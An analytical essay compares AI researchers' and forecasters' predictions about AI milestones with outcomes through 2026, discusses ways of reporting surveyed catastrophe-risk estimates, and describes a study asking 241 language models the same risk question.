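Nobody can check the catastrophe estimates, but the same researchers also forecast when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks, and some of these forecasts can now be compared with events. One task was to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one without further human help. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 chart of the forecasts, the date by which this had an even chance of happening was somewhat later than 2047, the corresponding date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

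In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd (2026) quotes the survey in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, so at least some results from that round are available after all. Todd also reports that AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, although formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, so it has very probably reached this milestone even if the first solution is flawed.

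Todd and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, have compared other groups' forecasts with what happened. Epoch AI's comparison covers 421 people who answered a survey about 2025 run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments.

| Forecast | Forecasters | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a long-standing maths problem | AI researchers, 2023 | After 2047 | By October 2026 |
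| AI solves a long-standing maths problem | AI researchers, 2024 | About 2054 | By October 2026 |
| Score on very hard maths problems (FrontierMath), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on hacking-contest tasks (Cybench), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% |
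| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The respondents' error about mathematics was too large for any wording AI Impacts has tried to have corrected it. The 2023 respondents expected the mathematical breakthrough to take at least eight times as long as it did, and the 2024 respondents expected it to take more than 15 times as long. By comparison, the fixed-years format doubled the forecast time until HLMI, and asking about full automation of labour instead of HLMI roughly quadrupled it.

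A 50% chance by 2054 still leaves room for an earlier date. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If they had given each of the 39 tasks a 10% chance of being feasible by now, about four should already be feasible even if the forecasts were well calibrated. People also discuss mathematics because it was so surprising, so scoring all 39 tasks would be a fairer test.

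Results for other tasks would probably be better. The 2023 respondents thought AI had at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website by 2028. Todd reports that by April 2026, AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours, so 2028 looks reasonable or slightly late.

The researchers also misjudged the order of events. They expected AI to be able to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. For that gap to be right, AI would have had to be able to write the novel in about 2006.

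Their errors haven't always been in the same direction, either. Grace and colleagues compare 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, and later respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. The 2016 respondents apparently gave dates that were too early for many narrow tasks, while the later ones gave dates that were far too late for the mathematics. So a reader can't correct the survey's dates by moving them all earlier by the same number of years.

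Over the past 18 months, however, most groups have underestimated AI progress. Todd judges that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, had given the mathematical breakthrough a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on economic output or employment by now.

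### From milestones to catastrophe

A good or bad record on milestones is limited evidence about catastrophe because the risk has two parts. Leaving aside harm from less advanced AI, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is

P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI arrives) × P(catastrophe if it arrives)

The milestones test only the forecasts of progress. Using the survey's original method, Adamczewski puts the chance of HLMI by 2110 at about 80%. If the chance of catastrophe within a century is 5%, the chance of catastrophe if HLMI arrives would be 5%/0.8, or 6.25%. If HLMI were certain to arrive in the next few years and that conditional chance stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe within the century would rise from 5% to only 6.25%.

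Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, which would raise the risk, but more capable AI could also help with safety research. Progress in mathematics doesn't show which effect is stronger.

Short-term accuracy is also a poor guide to whose long-term view to trust. AI Digest's respondents were much more worried than AI Impacts'. Three-quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, while only 38% of AI researchers gave 10% or more in 2023. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. If accuracy over one year doesn't distinguish these two groups, it is unlikely to show who is right about extinction.

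In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. The superforecasters' reputation for accuracy was a reason to prefer their figure, but that reason is weaker now because, as a group, they have since been among the worst at forecasting AI progress. Anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress should now raise it, but the superforecasters' errors don't make the experts' 3% correct.

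### Four ways to report the same answers

A policymaker who wanted to know in late 2023 what AI researchers thought about catastrophe could have received any of these summaries:

| Way of reporting | Result |
|---|---|
| One median | 5% |
| Range across the four wordings | Medians of 5% or 10%, means from 9% to 19% |
| Share above a threshold | Between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on the wording |
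| Distribution for the general question | Middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16% |

If a policymaker would act on any risk of 1% or more, the choice between median and mean hardly matters, because both meet that threshold under every wording. If the policymaker would act only on a risk of at least 10%, the median for the general question is too low to justify action, the median for the loss-of-control question is just high enough, and the mean for either question is clearly high enough. About half of the researchers gave estimates above the 10% threshold.

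The median is easy to remember, and a few extreme answers can't distort it. But it suggests much more agreement than exists. Someone who hears "AI researchers say 5%" may think most of them gave roughly that number.

The mean is sensitive to high answers, but it can still be justified. A policymaker who didn't know which researcher to believe could adopt the estimate of one picked at random. Averaged over all possible picks, the probability of catastrophe would be the mean, 16.2%, rather than the median. This treats every answer as equally credible, including any 50% from someone who meant "no idea". Choosing between the mean and the median changes the result by a factor of three, more than the wording does.

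Giving the medians as a range across wordings shows more clearly how the question affects the answer, but "5% to 10%" is easy to misread as the range of researchers' opinions, which is far wider. On the general question, at least one researcher in twenty answered 0%, and at least one in twenty answered 70% or more.

The share of researchers whose estimates are above a threshold shows disagreement in a single number, but the threshold needs careful wording. So many researchers answer exactly 10% that "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" can give very different shares. A threshold of 7% would avoid this problem, since few people choose that number.

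The whole distribution is the most informative of the four, and one sentence can report most of it: "Half of AI researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more, but answers ranged from 0% to over 70%, and another wording of the question doubled the median."

Keeping the question's wording also matters, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to restore it in *Introducing LEAP*. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) criticises the AI industry for quoting extinction probabilities that no data support. One example is an Anthropic researcher's estimate, from September 2026, of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone "within the next decade". A few lines later, Shendruk gives this as the chance by 2030, which cuts the period from ten years to about four.

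### Language models that repeat the polls

Published estimates now also influence what chatbots tell people. In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the standard deviation among the researchers.

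The usual formula gives the models' mean a standard error of 4.6/√241, or 0.3 points, half that of the researchers' mean. This doesn't make it twice as accurate, because the models learned from much of the same text and so probably share many of the same errors. Adding another hundred models would not remove those errors. The models mentioned surveys, polls, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and that chatbots may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

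Estimates rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to capability, so more capable models may rate the risk higher, but they may also have memorised published estimates better. Estimates from newer models were closer together than those from older models, but no higher.

Part of the 10% could be a wording effect. Kauk used AI Impacts' question word for word, but the prompt then listed four possible causes of a catastrophe, with examples such as engineered pathogens and AI systems that deceive people. The researchers' question had no list. Naming causes tends to raise people's estimates, and it might do the same to a model's. Kauk suggests varying the wording in future, and leaving out the list for half of the runs would be an easy first test.

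If researchers consult a chatbot before answering a future survey, their estimates may move towards 10%. The answers would then be closer together even if the researchers' views were no more settled.
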